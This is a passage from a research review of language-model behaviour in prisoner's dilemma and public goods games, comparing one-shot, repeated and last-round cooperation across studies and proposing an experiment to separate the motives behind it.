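| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 50 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
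| GPT-5 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The first three models had cooperated in a known last round, but with this sentence added they mostly defected in a game with no stated end, where continued cooperation could have earned them more. GPT-5, by contrast, kept cooperating in the open-ended game even when told to maximise its points, and it defected in the last of ten rounds without that instruction. Its choices followed the incentives more closely than the wording of the prompt. Pal and colleagues did not add the sentence to the ten-round games, so we don't know whether it would have made the other models defect only at the end or from the first round.

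How an experimenter describes a random ending can matter as much. Pal and colleagues cite earlier work by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 defected in every round when told of even a small chance that the game would stop. But in Pal and colleagues' own tests, the later model GPT-4o always cooperated in the opening round and after mutual cooperation, even when the game had a 50% chance of stopping after each round.

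Small changes in wording have large effects, so a test of last-round defection needs a control that differs only in what the prompt says about when the game ends. Pal and colleagues come closest, with two versions of a ten-round game that differ only in the words "at least". Without such a control, a late fall in cooperation is not enough to show that models defect because the game is ending, particularly if they did not know its length, as in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*.

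## What do language models do in one-shot dilemmas?

Recent language models almost always defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if the prompt tells them to maximise their own points, yet the same models mostly cooperate when the game repeats. Older models' cooperation rates ranged from 0 to 100%, and some models' rates varied across most of that range between studies that used different prompts.

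### Giving away 100 points

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had eight models play several one-shot games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model and its partner each start with 100 points and either keep them or give them to the other, who receives double. If both give, each finishes with 200 points, and if both keep, each finishes with 100. If only one gives, the giver finishes with nothing and the other with 300. In the public goods game, four players each contribute 100 points or keep them, and the experimenters double the contributions and split them equally. A contributor therefore gets back only 50 of its own 100 points.

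Li and Shirado compared models that answer directly with models that reason at length first, using one pair from each of four developers. The Anthropic pair was a single model with extended thinking switched off or on. The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials.

| Models (direct, then reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
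| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each model cooperated either at most 16% of the time or at least 95% of the time, whereas people cooperated in 28 to 64% of the one-shot games that Gächter and colleagues ran.

A model that rarely cooperates in one game can still give points away in another. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated only three times in the prisoner's dilemma, but it gave away an average of 49% of its points in the dictator game, where the recipient makes no choice.

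Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning within one model by having GPT-4o write out a set number of steps before choosing in the public goods game. It cooperated in 96% of trials without the extra steps and 33% with fifteen, and most of the drop occurred by five or six. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut cooperation by more than half. In one five-step example, GPT-4o's last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the prompt had not given it the goal of self-interest.

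### What counts as a one-shot test

Li and Shirado call these games single-shot, but their prompts describe future interaction as uncertain, so a self-interested player could have a reason to cooperate. With these payoffs or the standard ones, a 1/9 chance of a ten-round relationship with a tit-for-tat partner is enough for tit-for-tat to do as well as constant defection.

Other studies don't tell the model whether it will meet its partner again. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the rules and payoffs of a single game, and the model has to infer that no further round will follow.

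Some papers use "one-shot" even more loosely. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) applies the term to the first round of a repeated game, where the partner can still retaliate. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) changes the model's opponent over 100 rounds, which is closer to a series of single meetings.

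In the strictest tests, researchers tell the model that there will be no further round. Zheng and colleagues do this in games of exactly one round. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses single-round trials with strangers, and in some of these the model's choice is anonymous and unrecorded. The table compares cooperation rates for models that appear in more than one study.

| Model | Li and Shirado: future uncertain | Zheng and colleagues: exactly one round | Tewolde and colleagues: future not mentioned |
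|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 22% | About half |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 96% | 25% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 13% | Not tested |
| o1 | 16% | 0% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

DeepSeek-R1 defected every time under both Li and Shirado's prompt and Zheng and colleagues' prompt. DeepSeek-V3 and o1 cooperated at most 16% of the time under either. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 cooperated far less when told there was only one round, although the prompts also differed in other ways.

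GPT-4o cooperated less in *CoopEval* than in Li and Shirado's experiment. The payoffs can't explain the difference, because those in *CoopEval* (3, 2, 1 and 0) are exactly one hundredth of Li and Shirado's. But Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points and had GPT-4o reason step by step. They also had each model choose a probability for each action, and a program drew the action from those probabilities. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was always better and still mixed the two to "stay unpredictable", so some of its cooperation was a by-product of randomising.

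### How much a future changes each model's behaviour

The most informative measure is the difference between a model's cooperation in a one-shot game and in a repeated version of the same game. Zheng and colleagues tested six models on both versions. The table gives this difference in percentage points, with cooperation in the repeated games averaged over all rounds.

| Model | Exactly one round → exactly four | Exactly one round → 75% chance of another | 0% chance of another → 75% chance |
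|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +25.0 | +14.7 | +5.4 |
| o1 | +3.1 | +4.3 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −7.0 | +61.2 | −1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +15.6 | +40.9 | +3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +8.6 | +1.0 | +10.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +1.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

The last column best isolates the effect of possible future rounds, because the two versions state the length of the game in the same way and differ in the probability of more rounds. That effect was small for most of these models. The middle column also includes the effect of wording, which accounts for almost all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 61-point rise. DeepSeek-V3 had the largest change in the last column, but its one-shot rate of 3.1% seems to represent one cooperative choice out of 32. With samples that small, many of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

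Tewolde and colleagues found a much larger effect in newer models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. Every model played every other and a copy of itself. In the repeated version, the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round with the same partner and showed the last three rounds. The table gives each model's average points per round, with later rounds weighted less because a game is less likely to reach them.

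| Model | One-shot | Repeated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.278 | 1.812 | +0.534 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.167 | 1.815 | +0.648 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | 1.056 | 1.772 | +0.716 |
| Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | 1.167 | 1.771 | +0.604 |
| GPT-4o | 0.722 | 1.747 | +1.025 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.194 | 1.701 | +0.507 |
| Average | 1.097 | 1.770 | +0.673 |

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2, so the group's average payoff equals 1 plus its cooperation rate. These averages therefore imply a cooperation rate of about 10% in the one-shot game and 77% in the repeated one.

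A model's payoff also depends on its partners' choices, so it doesn't show how often that model cooperated. But repetition raised cooperation among the five newer entries as a group, counting Gemini 3 Flash twice, by at least about 70 percentage points. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in the one-shot game, so the other five must have averaged only about 2%. In the repeated game, they averaged at least 72%, even if GPT-4o cooperated every time.

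The effect was smaller in a three-player public goods game, where average payoffs imply a rise from 3% to 33%. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in both games at any continuation probability of at least 0.5, so this threshold does not explain the difference.

Tewolde and colleagues also tested a prisoner's dilemma in which partners changed every round but could see each other's past choices. Cooperation averaged 36 to 41%, depending on how much of the past the prompt showed. The models cooperated more when future partners would know what they had done, but not as much as when they expected to face the same partner again.

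Whether another round was possible affected cooperation more than how likely it was. With the same partner, cooperation averaged 86% when the chance of another round was 70%, 77% when it was 80%, and 84% when it was 90%. This is compatible with theory, since all three probabilities are above the grim-trigger threshold. With changing partners, cooperation tended to be higher when another round was less likely, which is harder to explain by incentives.

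Repetition can have little effect on cooperation when the prompt is vague about it. Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds of their public goods game without telling them in advance that it would repeat. Groups made up only of o1 cooperated about 20% of the time throughout, the same as in the single-shot game.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) moved toward the one-shot case by raising the chance that a game would end after each round. At 75%, a Gemini model defected unconditionally, while an OpenAI model cooperated unconditionally. Such a game lasts 1.33 rounds on average, but another round is always possible, so the OpenAI model's cooperation does not establish what it would do in a game known to last one round.

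### Why one-shot and last-round choices can differ

In a known last round, as in a one-shot game, the players have no later rounds together, but they have already played each other. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 56 to 59% of known last rounds, whereas in *CoopEval* Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in one-shot games. This difference could be due to the different models and prompts, or to the partner's cooperation in earlier rounds.

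A one-shot game gives the model only the payoffs, which can be enough for it to recall a standard answer. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash identifies the game as "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma", although the prompt neither names the game nor uses the words "cooperate" and "defect". The model then calculates its expected payoff and defects. A prompt with a long record of mutual cooperation may instead lead the model to recall textbook material on tit-for-tat and reciprocity. This would fit Teo's suggestion that models recall a typical response for each type of game.

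A model could also do the reverse, cooperating in a one-shot game and defecting in a known last round. In Li and Shirado's prompt, the model chooses whether to give points to a partner, which may sound more like a request for generosity than a test of strategy. A prompt that includes "round 10 of 10" may instead elicit the standard argument for defecting at the end. None of these experiments showed one model doing both under otherwise matching prompts.

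Seeing more history can make models less cooperative. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds models could see, from 0 to 80, while telling them that another round was very likely. Seeing more rounds weakened their intention to cooperate. In the version of *CoopEval* with changing partners, models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history.

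### Does more reasoning lead to more defection?

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning reduces cooperation in all four model families. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, nearly all of the effect comes from the OpenAI and Google models, whose cooperation rates fell by 79 and 93 percentage points. Claude's rate fell by only four points, and DeepSeek-V3 already defected in 97 of 100 trials without explicit reasoning.

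Most of these comparisons are also between models that were trained differently. GPT-4o and o1, for example, may differ in more than how long they reason. Comparisons within one model avoid this problem, but the size of the effect varies widely. Additional reasoning steps reduced GPT-4o's cooperation in the public goods game from 96% to 33%, while extended thinking reduced Claude 3.7's from 99% to 93%.

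Newer models can defect without reasoning first. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash consistently defected in the one-shot games with reasoning on or off, and with it off, the model gave its choice without any explanation. Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model, also defected. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train even non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models. If so, a model could have learned the conclusion without having to work it out each time.

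These newer models were also told to maximise their own points, which makes defection the correct choice in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Their choices show that they can identify defection as correct, but not that they would prefer it without the instruction. Reasoning alone does not determine whether a model defects. With extended thinking on, Claude 3.7 cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's trials but in 25% of Zheng and colleagues' one-round games.

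Evidence from other settings is mixed too. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models often had trouble sustaining cooperation in a public goods game where players could enforce norms. But Affonso found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its reasoning ability did.

### Testing for carry-over from training

None of these results shows that training in repeated games carries over to one-shot games, because the researchers only compared general-purpose models that were already trained, under different prompts.

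To detect carry-over, researchers would need to test a model with the same one-shot prompt before and after training it by reward in repeated games. The prompt should state that there is exactly one round. Another copy of the model would need a similar amount of training in one-round games. If only the copy trained in repeated games became more cooperative, the likely cause would be repetition rather than extra training.

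## What does behaviour at the end reveal about learned reciprocity?

An agent's last move doesn't reliably show why it cooperated earlier. An agent that gives its partner's payoff some weight can still defect when no round can follow, and one that gives it no weight can still cooperate. It is therefore unsafe to conclude, as researchers often do, that final defection shows the earlier cooperation was instrumental (it served only to keep the partner cooperating), or that final cooperation shows the agent values cooperation for its own sake.

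Two studies of language models give opposite interpretations of cooperation in the last round. Affonso suggests that it may be a terminal value for some Claude models, while Pal and colleagues call it a "failure to exploit the opponent".

Economists have the same difficulty with people. Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, distinguish altruism from two kinds of reciprocity: intrinsic reciprocity, in which people return past kindness, and instrumental reciprocity, in which they act on what they expect their partner to do. In their indefinitely repeated game, players sometimes accepted a loss that benefited someone else. The results mostly fitted instrumental reciprocity, although past kindness also had a subtler effect.

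### How much concern does it take to cooperate?

Suppose an agent treats each point its partner earns as worth *a* points of its own. A selfish agent has *a* = 0, and an agent that values both players equally has *a* = 1.

If the partner cooperates in the last round, cooperation is worth 3 + 3a to the agent and defection is worth 5, so the agent cooperates if a is at least 2/3. If the partner defects, cooperation is worth 5a and defection is worth 1 + a, so the agent cooperates if a is at least 1/4.

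An agent needs less concern for its partner to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. When it cooperates with a defector, it loses 1 point and its partner gains 4, whereas with a cooperator it loses 2 and its partner gains 3. An agent that puts a weight of 0.5 on its partner's points would therefore cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator. A reciprocator does the opposite, and no fixed weight can produce that behaviour.

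In a known last round, people behave more like reciprocators than like players who put a fixed weight on their partner's payoff. With the payoffs that Reuben and Suetens used in 2012 (33, 22, 15 and 10), that weight would have to be at least 0.92 for a player to cooperate with a cooperator, but only 0.28 to cooperate with a defector. Fixed weights would therefore produce at least as much cooperation with defectors as with cooperators. Instead, players who moved second cooperated in 21% of last rounds if their partner had cooperated and in 6% if their partner had defected. The experiment could still have missed people with a good deal of concern for their partner, because cooperating with a cooperator meant giving up a third of their payoff.

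Raising the temptation payoff measures how much an agent will give up for a partner that cooperates.

| Temptation payoff | Points the agent gives up by cooperating | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 4 | 1.33 |

When the temptation payoff is above 6, the players earn more in total if one exploits the other than if both cooperate, so even an agent that valued both players' payoffs equally would defect. An agent that keeps cooperating at a temptation payoff of 7 is probably not weighing the two payoffs at all.

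Pal and colleagues used payoffs that would make this measurement even simpler. Each player got 10 for mutual cooperation and x for mutual defection, while a lone cooperator got 0 and a lone defector got 10 + x. The weight on the partner's payoff needed to justify cooperating is then x/10, whatever the partner does. Claude Sonnet 4 kept cooperating after mutual cooperation at every value of x up to 9, but the prompt described a game of several rounds, so the prospect of future cooperation could explain its choices. In a known last round, cooperating at x = 9 would imply a weight of at least 0.9.

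Concern for the partner and the prospect of future rounds can also combine to sustain cooperation. Against a partner that plays grim trigger, a selfish agent needs a 50% chance of another round to make cooperation worthwhile. An agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight of 0.2 needs a 37% chance, and one with a weight of 0.5 needs only 20%. All three would defect against a cooperator in a known last round. Defection in that round suggests that an agent's weight is below 2/3, but not that it is zero.

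### Why might an agent cooperate in the last round?

Concern for the partner is one unselfish explanation. *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Chakraborty, 2023) compares it with two others, duty and efficiency. A player motivated by duty gets a fixed bonus from cooperating, whatever the partner does, while a player who seeks efficiency gets a fixed bonus only when both cooperate.

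Shrinking all the payoffs can separate these motives. With the standard payoffs, a bonus must be worth at least 2 points to make a player cooperate with a cooperator. If every payoff falls to a hundredth of its value, a bonus of 0.02 is enough. But a player who cares about the partner's payoff must still give it a weight of at least 2/3, because both players' payoffs shrink by the same factor.

In Chakraborty's main experiment, 90 students played five-round games in which payoffs shrank every round. They cooperated in 12% of last rounds when payoffs fell by a quarter each round, and in 23% when payoffs fell by three-quarters. In the last round of the games with the faster decline, a player gained less than one Canadian cent by defecting against a cooperator.

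After both players had cooperated in round four, they cooperated 93% of the time in round five, which suggests that they weren't choosing at random even though little was at stake. Chakraborty estimates that 36 to 45% of the students sought efficiency, 6 to 20% were altruistic, 1 to 4% acted from duty, and the rest were selfish. Most of the unselfish students seemed to value mutual cooperation, and few cooperated regardless of what their partner did.

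An agent may also follow a rule, such as tit-for-tat, without considering how many rounds remain. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such backward-looking behaviour in small open language models. The study tested seven model families at three stages: after pretraining, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues told the fine-tuned and further-trained models that a round of a public goods game was the last, and either showed or hid the record of earlier rounds. Keeping the money earned more whatever the record contained, so a selfish player should have ignored it. Showing the record reduced contributions from about 52% to 36% in the fine-tuned models and from about 47% to 35% in the further-trained ones. This suggests that the models responded to past behaviour for reasons unrelated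 to future rounds. But the effect varied greatly between model families, and hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which may have affected contributions.

An agent that fails to notice the horizon can make the same choices as one following a rule that ignores it. The agent may also have no horizon to notice, as in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), where models that could exchange messages played fifteen rounds without being told how many there would be. They cooperated in 89 to 95% of valid choices up to the end. The paper's first version compared this with the backward-induction prediction of constant defection. The second version withdrew the comparison because that prediction applies only when the players know which round is last.

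An agent may also correctly understand whether the game is likely to continue but fail to act on that information. Liu and colleagues gave models identical records of past play and told them either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another.

| Game | Cooperation when told the round is last | Cooperation when told of a 99% chance of another |
|---|---|---|
| Three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma | 61% | 64% |
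| Public goods game | 74% | 73% |
| Shared-resource game | 44% | 59% |

The models responded to the statement in the shared-resource game but hardly at all, on average, in the other two, so an inability to read it can't be the whole explanation. The 15-point difference can't be attributed to the horizon alone, because the second prompt also said that the model's actions would be visible in future rounds and asked it to maximise its long-run points.

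Some of this cooperation may have no motive behind it. In repeated play of the three-player dilemma, the pretrained models cooperated in 53 to 54% of their choices whether the total benefit to others was 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times. Random choice would produce a similar rate. If an agent ignores the payoffs, its cooperation in a last round is weak evidence of concern for its partner.

Alternatively, the agent may understand the announcement but doubt it. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger and ten more rounds will follow if the announcement is false. Defecting now gains 2 points but loses 2 in each of those later rounds. A 10% chance that the announcement is false is therefore enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

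Language models sometimes have grounds for such doubt. Teo's printed prompt, for example, labelled the third of ten rounds as final. The prompt in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* gave a 70% chance of another round after each one, but every game lasted thirty rounds. At 70%, only about one game in 31,000 would reach round thirty. A model that saw the round number could have worked out that the stated chance was probably wrong.

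Finally, an agent may expect someone outside the game to judge its choice. If it values that person's approval at 2 points or more, it should cooperate with a cooperator even when no rounds remain. Researchers could test this by making choices anonymous and unrecorded, as in Jung and colleagues' one-shot trials, but a model might not believe that nobody will read its answer.

An agent's stated reasons don't show which explanation is correct. Affonso reports that the Claude models mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in the last round, which is consistent with caring about the partner, following a rule or wanting to look good. Written reasoning can also be incomplete. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* examined the internal activity of a 14-billion-parameter model, using a method that estimates which words the model is inclined to produce. In 71% of rounds,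 words related to punishment appeared among the top twenty candidates at some point but never in the written reasoning. This criterion is easy to meet because the method examined many points in each round, and the finding concerns only one model.

### Why might an agent defect in the last round?

A selfish agent may defect at the end because it has worked out that defection earns 5 points and cooperation earns 3, or because it has learned that this is what players do then. If the payoffs change, an agent that calculates should change its choice, but one that follows a habit may not.

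Reuben and Suetens (2018), in *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, found the habit in people. Pairs of students played one round, with a 50% chance of a second. The student who moved second in each round chose in advance how to respond to cooperation and defection in both rounds. The researchers set the payoffs so that returning cooperation in the first round and defecting in the second could never earn more than always defecting. At best, it earned 62 points in one version and 55 in the other, compared with 62.5 for always defecting in both versions.

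Even after practice, 19% of the strategies second movers chose in the first version were to return cooperation and then defect. In the second version, where the mistake was more expensive, the share was 6%. The cost mattered, but Reuben and Suetens conclude that it can't fully explain how often people chose this strategy. People may be following a general habit of building a reputation while a relationship lasts, which usually serves them well elsewhere.

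A language model could similarly recall a textbook answer about last rounds without comparing the payoffs. Neutral names for the two moves make this less likely but don't rule it out, because the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are also familiar. The 14-billion-parameter model seemed to recognise the type of situation. Words such as "strategy" and the Chinese for "some players" kept appearing in its internal activity, although its prompt had already used "cooperate" and "defect".

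An agent that is willing to return cooperation may also defect because it expects its partner to defect. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2021), people played either games of exactly eight rounds or games with a 7/8 chance of another round. They regularly estimated how likely their partner was to cooperate. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, the average estimate for round eight was below 60% in the fixed-length games and above 95% in the others. The players had seen the same behaviour from their partners, so the difference came from how they expected the end of the game to change it.

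An expectation like this can change the choice of someone who values mutual cooperation. Suppose an agent gets a bonus worth 2.5 points from mutual cooperation, and its partner cooperates with probability q. On average, cooperating is then worth 5.5q points and defecting 1 + 4q, so the agent cooperates only if q is at least 2/3. It would cooperate in the last round if it thought its partner was 95% likely to do the same, and defect if it thought the chance was 60%.

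A selfish agent would defect in both cases. An agent that gives a fixed weight to its partner's payoff would do the opposite, becoming more willing to cooperate as its partner became less likely to. This is because the weight it needs in order to cooperate is (1 + q)/(4 − q), which falls as q, the partner's probability of cooperating, falls. Fear of the partner's defection is therefore a reason to defect mainly for agents that want to return cooperation or share in it.

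Expectations that a partner would defect accounted for more than half of the last-round fall in cooperation in Reuben and Suetens's 2012 experiment. First movers who expected defection were mostly right, so one player's instrumental cooperation can lead another player, who might otherwise have cooperated, to defect.

Mistaken beliefs about a partner can produce what looks like an endgame effect even when an agent cannot foresee the end of the game. The 14-billion-parameter model had no information that its game against tit-for-tat would end after round thirty, but its average probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly misidentified tit-for-tat as a partner that always defects.

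### What does horizon-awareness imply?

Horizon-awareness is an agent's ability to tell how many rounds remain and to act on it. If an agent has this ability and reciprocates only for the sake of future rounds, its cooperation depends on how many more rounds it expects, whether or not anyone announces the end. For example, an agent sharing a task with another might infer from a nearly finished list of jobs that they will soon have no reason to interact.

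A selfish agent doesn't have to be certain that the game is ending to have reason to defect. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that plans to return to cooperation should defect once it thinks the chance of another round is below 2/3. Keeping the last round secret doesn't prevent this if the agent can guess when the end is near. People do guess, as players did in Duffy and colleagues' random-length games, and they often guess wrongly.

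An agent may also expect its partner to defect if it thinks the partner believes the game is about to end, even when the agent itself is confident that more rounds will follow.

Pal and colleagues tested whether models respond to the chance of another round. They told the models that the game had a 1, 10, 20 or 50% chance of stopping after each round. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B did not change their strategies. As the stopping probability rose, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less on its opening move and after mutual cooperation, while GPT-5 cooperated less after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection.

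The two models that didn't change may still have taken the horizon into account. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation as long as the chance of another round is at least 50%, and all four versions met that condition. A stricter test would lower that chance to 40% or less, where a selfish agent can no longer justify cooperating.

Knowing when a game will end makes endgame defection possible but not inevitable. The resilient cooperators in Mao and colleagues' month-long experiment knew that every game lasted ten rounds, and most of them had decided not to defect first. Chakraborty's students also knew which round was last. Knowing that no rounds remain removes one reason to cooperate, but people with other reasons may continue.

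The opposite case, where an agent cooperates in the last round only because it can't tell the round is last, is more worrying for anyone who relies on its cooperation. That cooperation may disappear when a later version learns to count rounds or someone adds a countdown to its input. Cooperation in last rounds is therefore weak evidence of future cooperation unless the agent knew those rounds were the last.

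### An experiment to separate the explanations

The experiment should train agents only in games with random endings. If the training games had announced last rounds, the agents would learn from reward to defect there, and the test would only confirm that the training had worked. If they train only with random endings, their response to an announced end in the test has to come from whatever else they have learned.

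Researchers could separately train twenty copies of an open language model in prisoner's dilemmas with a 90% chance of another round. Half the partners would play grim trigger and half would always defect. Compared with always defecting, opening with cooperation would gain an average of 16 points with the grim-trigger partners and lose 1 with the defectors. Training should therefore produce agents that open with cooperation and continue only if it is returned. The prompts would state the payoffs, and the payoff for defecting against a cooperator would vary so that the agents learn to read it. In some training rounds, the agent would see its partner's move before choosing.

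The agents also need to understand a countdown. Each copy of the model could practise a task with no partner, such as the one by Pardo and colleagues in which an agent should stay where it is until the last step and then jump. This would teach it to use the number of steps left without rewarding any particular behaviour towards a partner. A control copy would practise the countdown task but play no games.

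For the main test, the researchers would freeze the models' weights and give every agent the same record of nine rounds of mutual cooperation. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the researchers would vary only what they tell the agents about the future. They would say that round ten is the last, say that another round will follow, or not say when the game ends.

Researchers could test whether agents believe an announcement that a round is the last by showing some agents a record of several earlier games in which play continued after the announced last round, and others a record in which it always stopped. A single false announcement isn't enough, because the agent can't know that it is false until another round begins. Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014), in *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, did something similar with people. They told some players that they would meet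 twice and surprised others with a second meeting.

The researchers would also vary three other things:

- **The partner's move.** In some last rounds the agent would see its partner cooperate or defect before choosing, so it would not have to guess.
- **The temptation.** It would range from 2.5 to 7. At 2.5, a selfish agent should cooperate with a partner that has already cooperated, because cooperation earns 3.
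- **The relationship.** Some tests would be one-shot meetings with a stranger, described as lasting exactly one round.

After each choice, the researchers would ask the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, how many rounds remained and what payoff each move would have given. Asking before the choice might prompt the agent to think about the end of the game. They would report results separately for agents that answered incorrectly.

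All of the explanations predict cooperation when the end is hidden. The table gives their predictions for the other tests.

| Explanation | Announced last round | One-shot stranger | What should reverse the last-round choice | What should not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the partner, with a weight of 0.8 | Cooperates | Cooperates | A temptation above 5.4 | Seeing the partner defect |
| A rule of returning cooperation | Cooperates | Cooperates if the rule opens that way | Seeing the partner defect | A higher temptation |
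| Failure to notice or use the horizon | Cooperates | Cooperates | Seeing the partner defect | A record of true announcements |
| Disbelief in the announcement | Cooperates | Cooperates | A record of true announcements | A promise that nobody will see the choice |
| Expecting to be judged | Cooperates | Cooperates | A believable promise that nobody will see the choice | A record of true announcements |
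| Calculating its own payoff | Defects | Defects | A record of false announcements, or a temptation of 2.5 after the partner has cooperated | Describing the game as a different task |
| Recalling a textbook answer | Defects | Defects | Describing the game as a different task | A record of false announcements |
| Expecting the partner to defect | Defects | Depends on what it expects of strangers | Seeing the partner cooperate | Describing the game as a different task |

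An agent that cooperates by rule and one that fails to use the horizon make nearly the same choices in the games, but the countdown task helps to distinguish them. If an agent jumps at the right time in that task and can say that no rounds remain in the game, its cooperation more likely comes from a rule. If it also fails the countdown task, it probably can't use the horizon. This isn't conclusive, because an agent might use a countdown in one setting and overlook it in another.

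The control shows how much of the behaviour comes from the training games. If the control cooperates in announced last rounds as often as the trained copies do, repeated play probably didn't create that cooperation. If only the trained copies cooperate, the other tests can help identify why.

Training many copies matters more than questioning one copy many times, since a single model may give nearly the same answer every time. If all twenty trained copies defected in the announced last round, the researchers could be 95% confident that at least 86% of copies trained in the same way would do so. If they trained eight copies and all eight defected, that lower bound would fall to 69%.

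Repeating the experiment with networks trained from scratch would rule out textbooks as the explanation, because those agents would have read nothing about the prisoner's dilemma. They would need to receive the payoffs and the countdown as numbers, and researchers would have to test the agents' understanding through their choices in other tasks instead of asking them.
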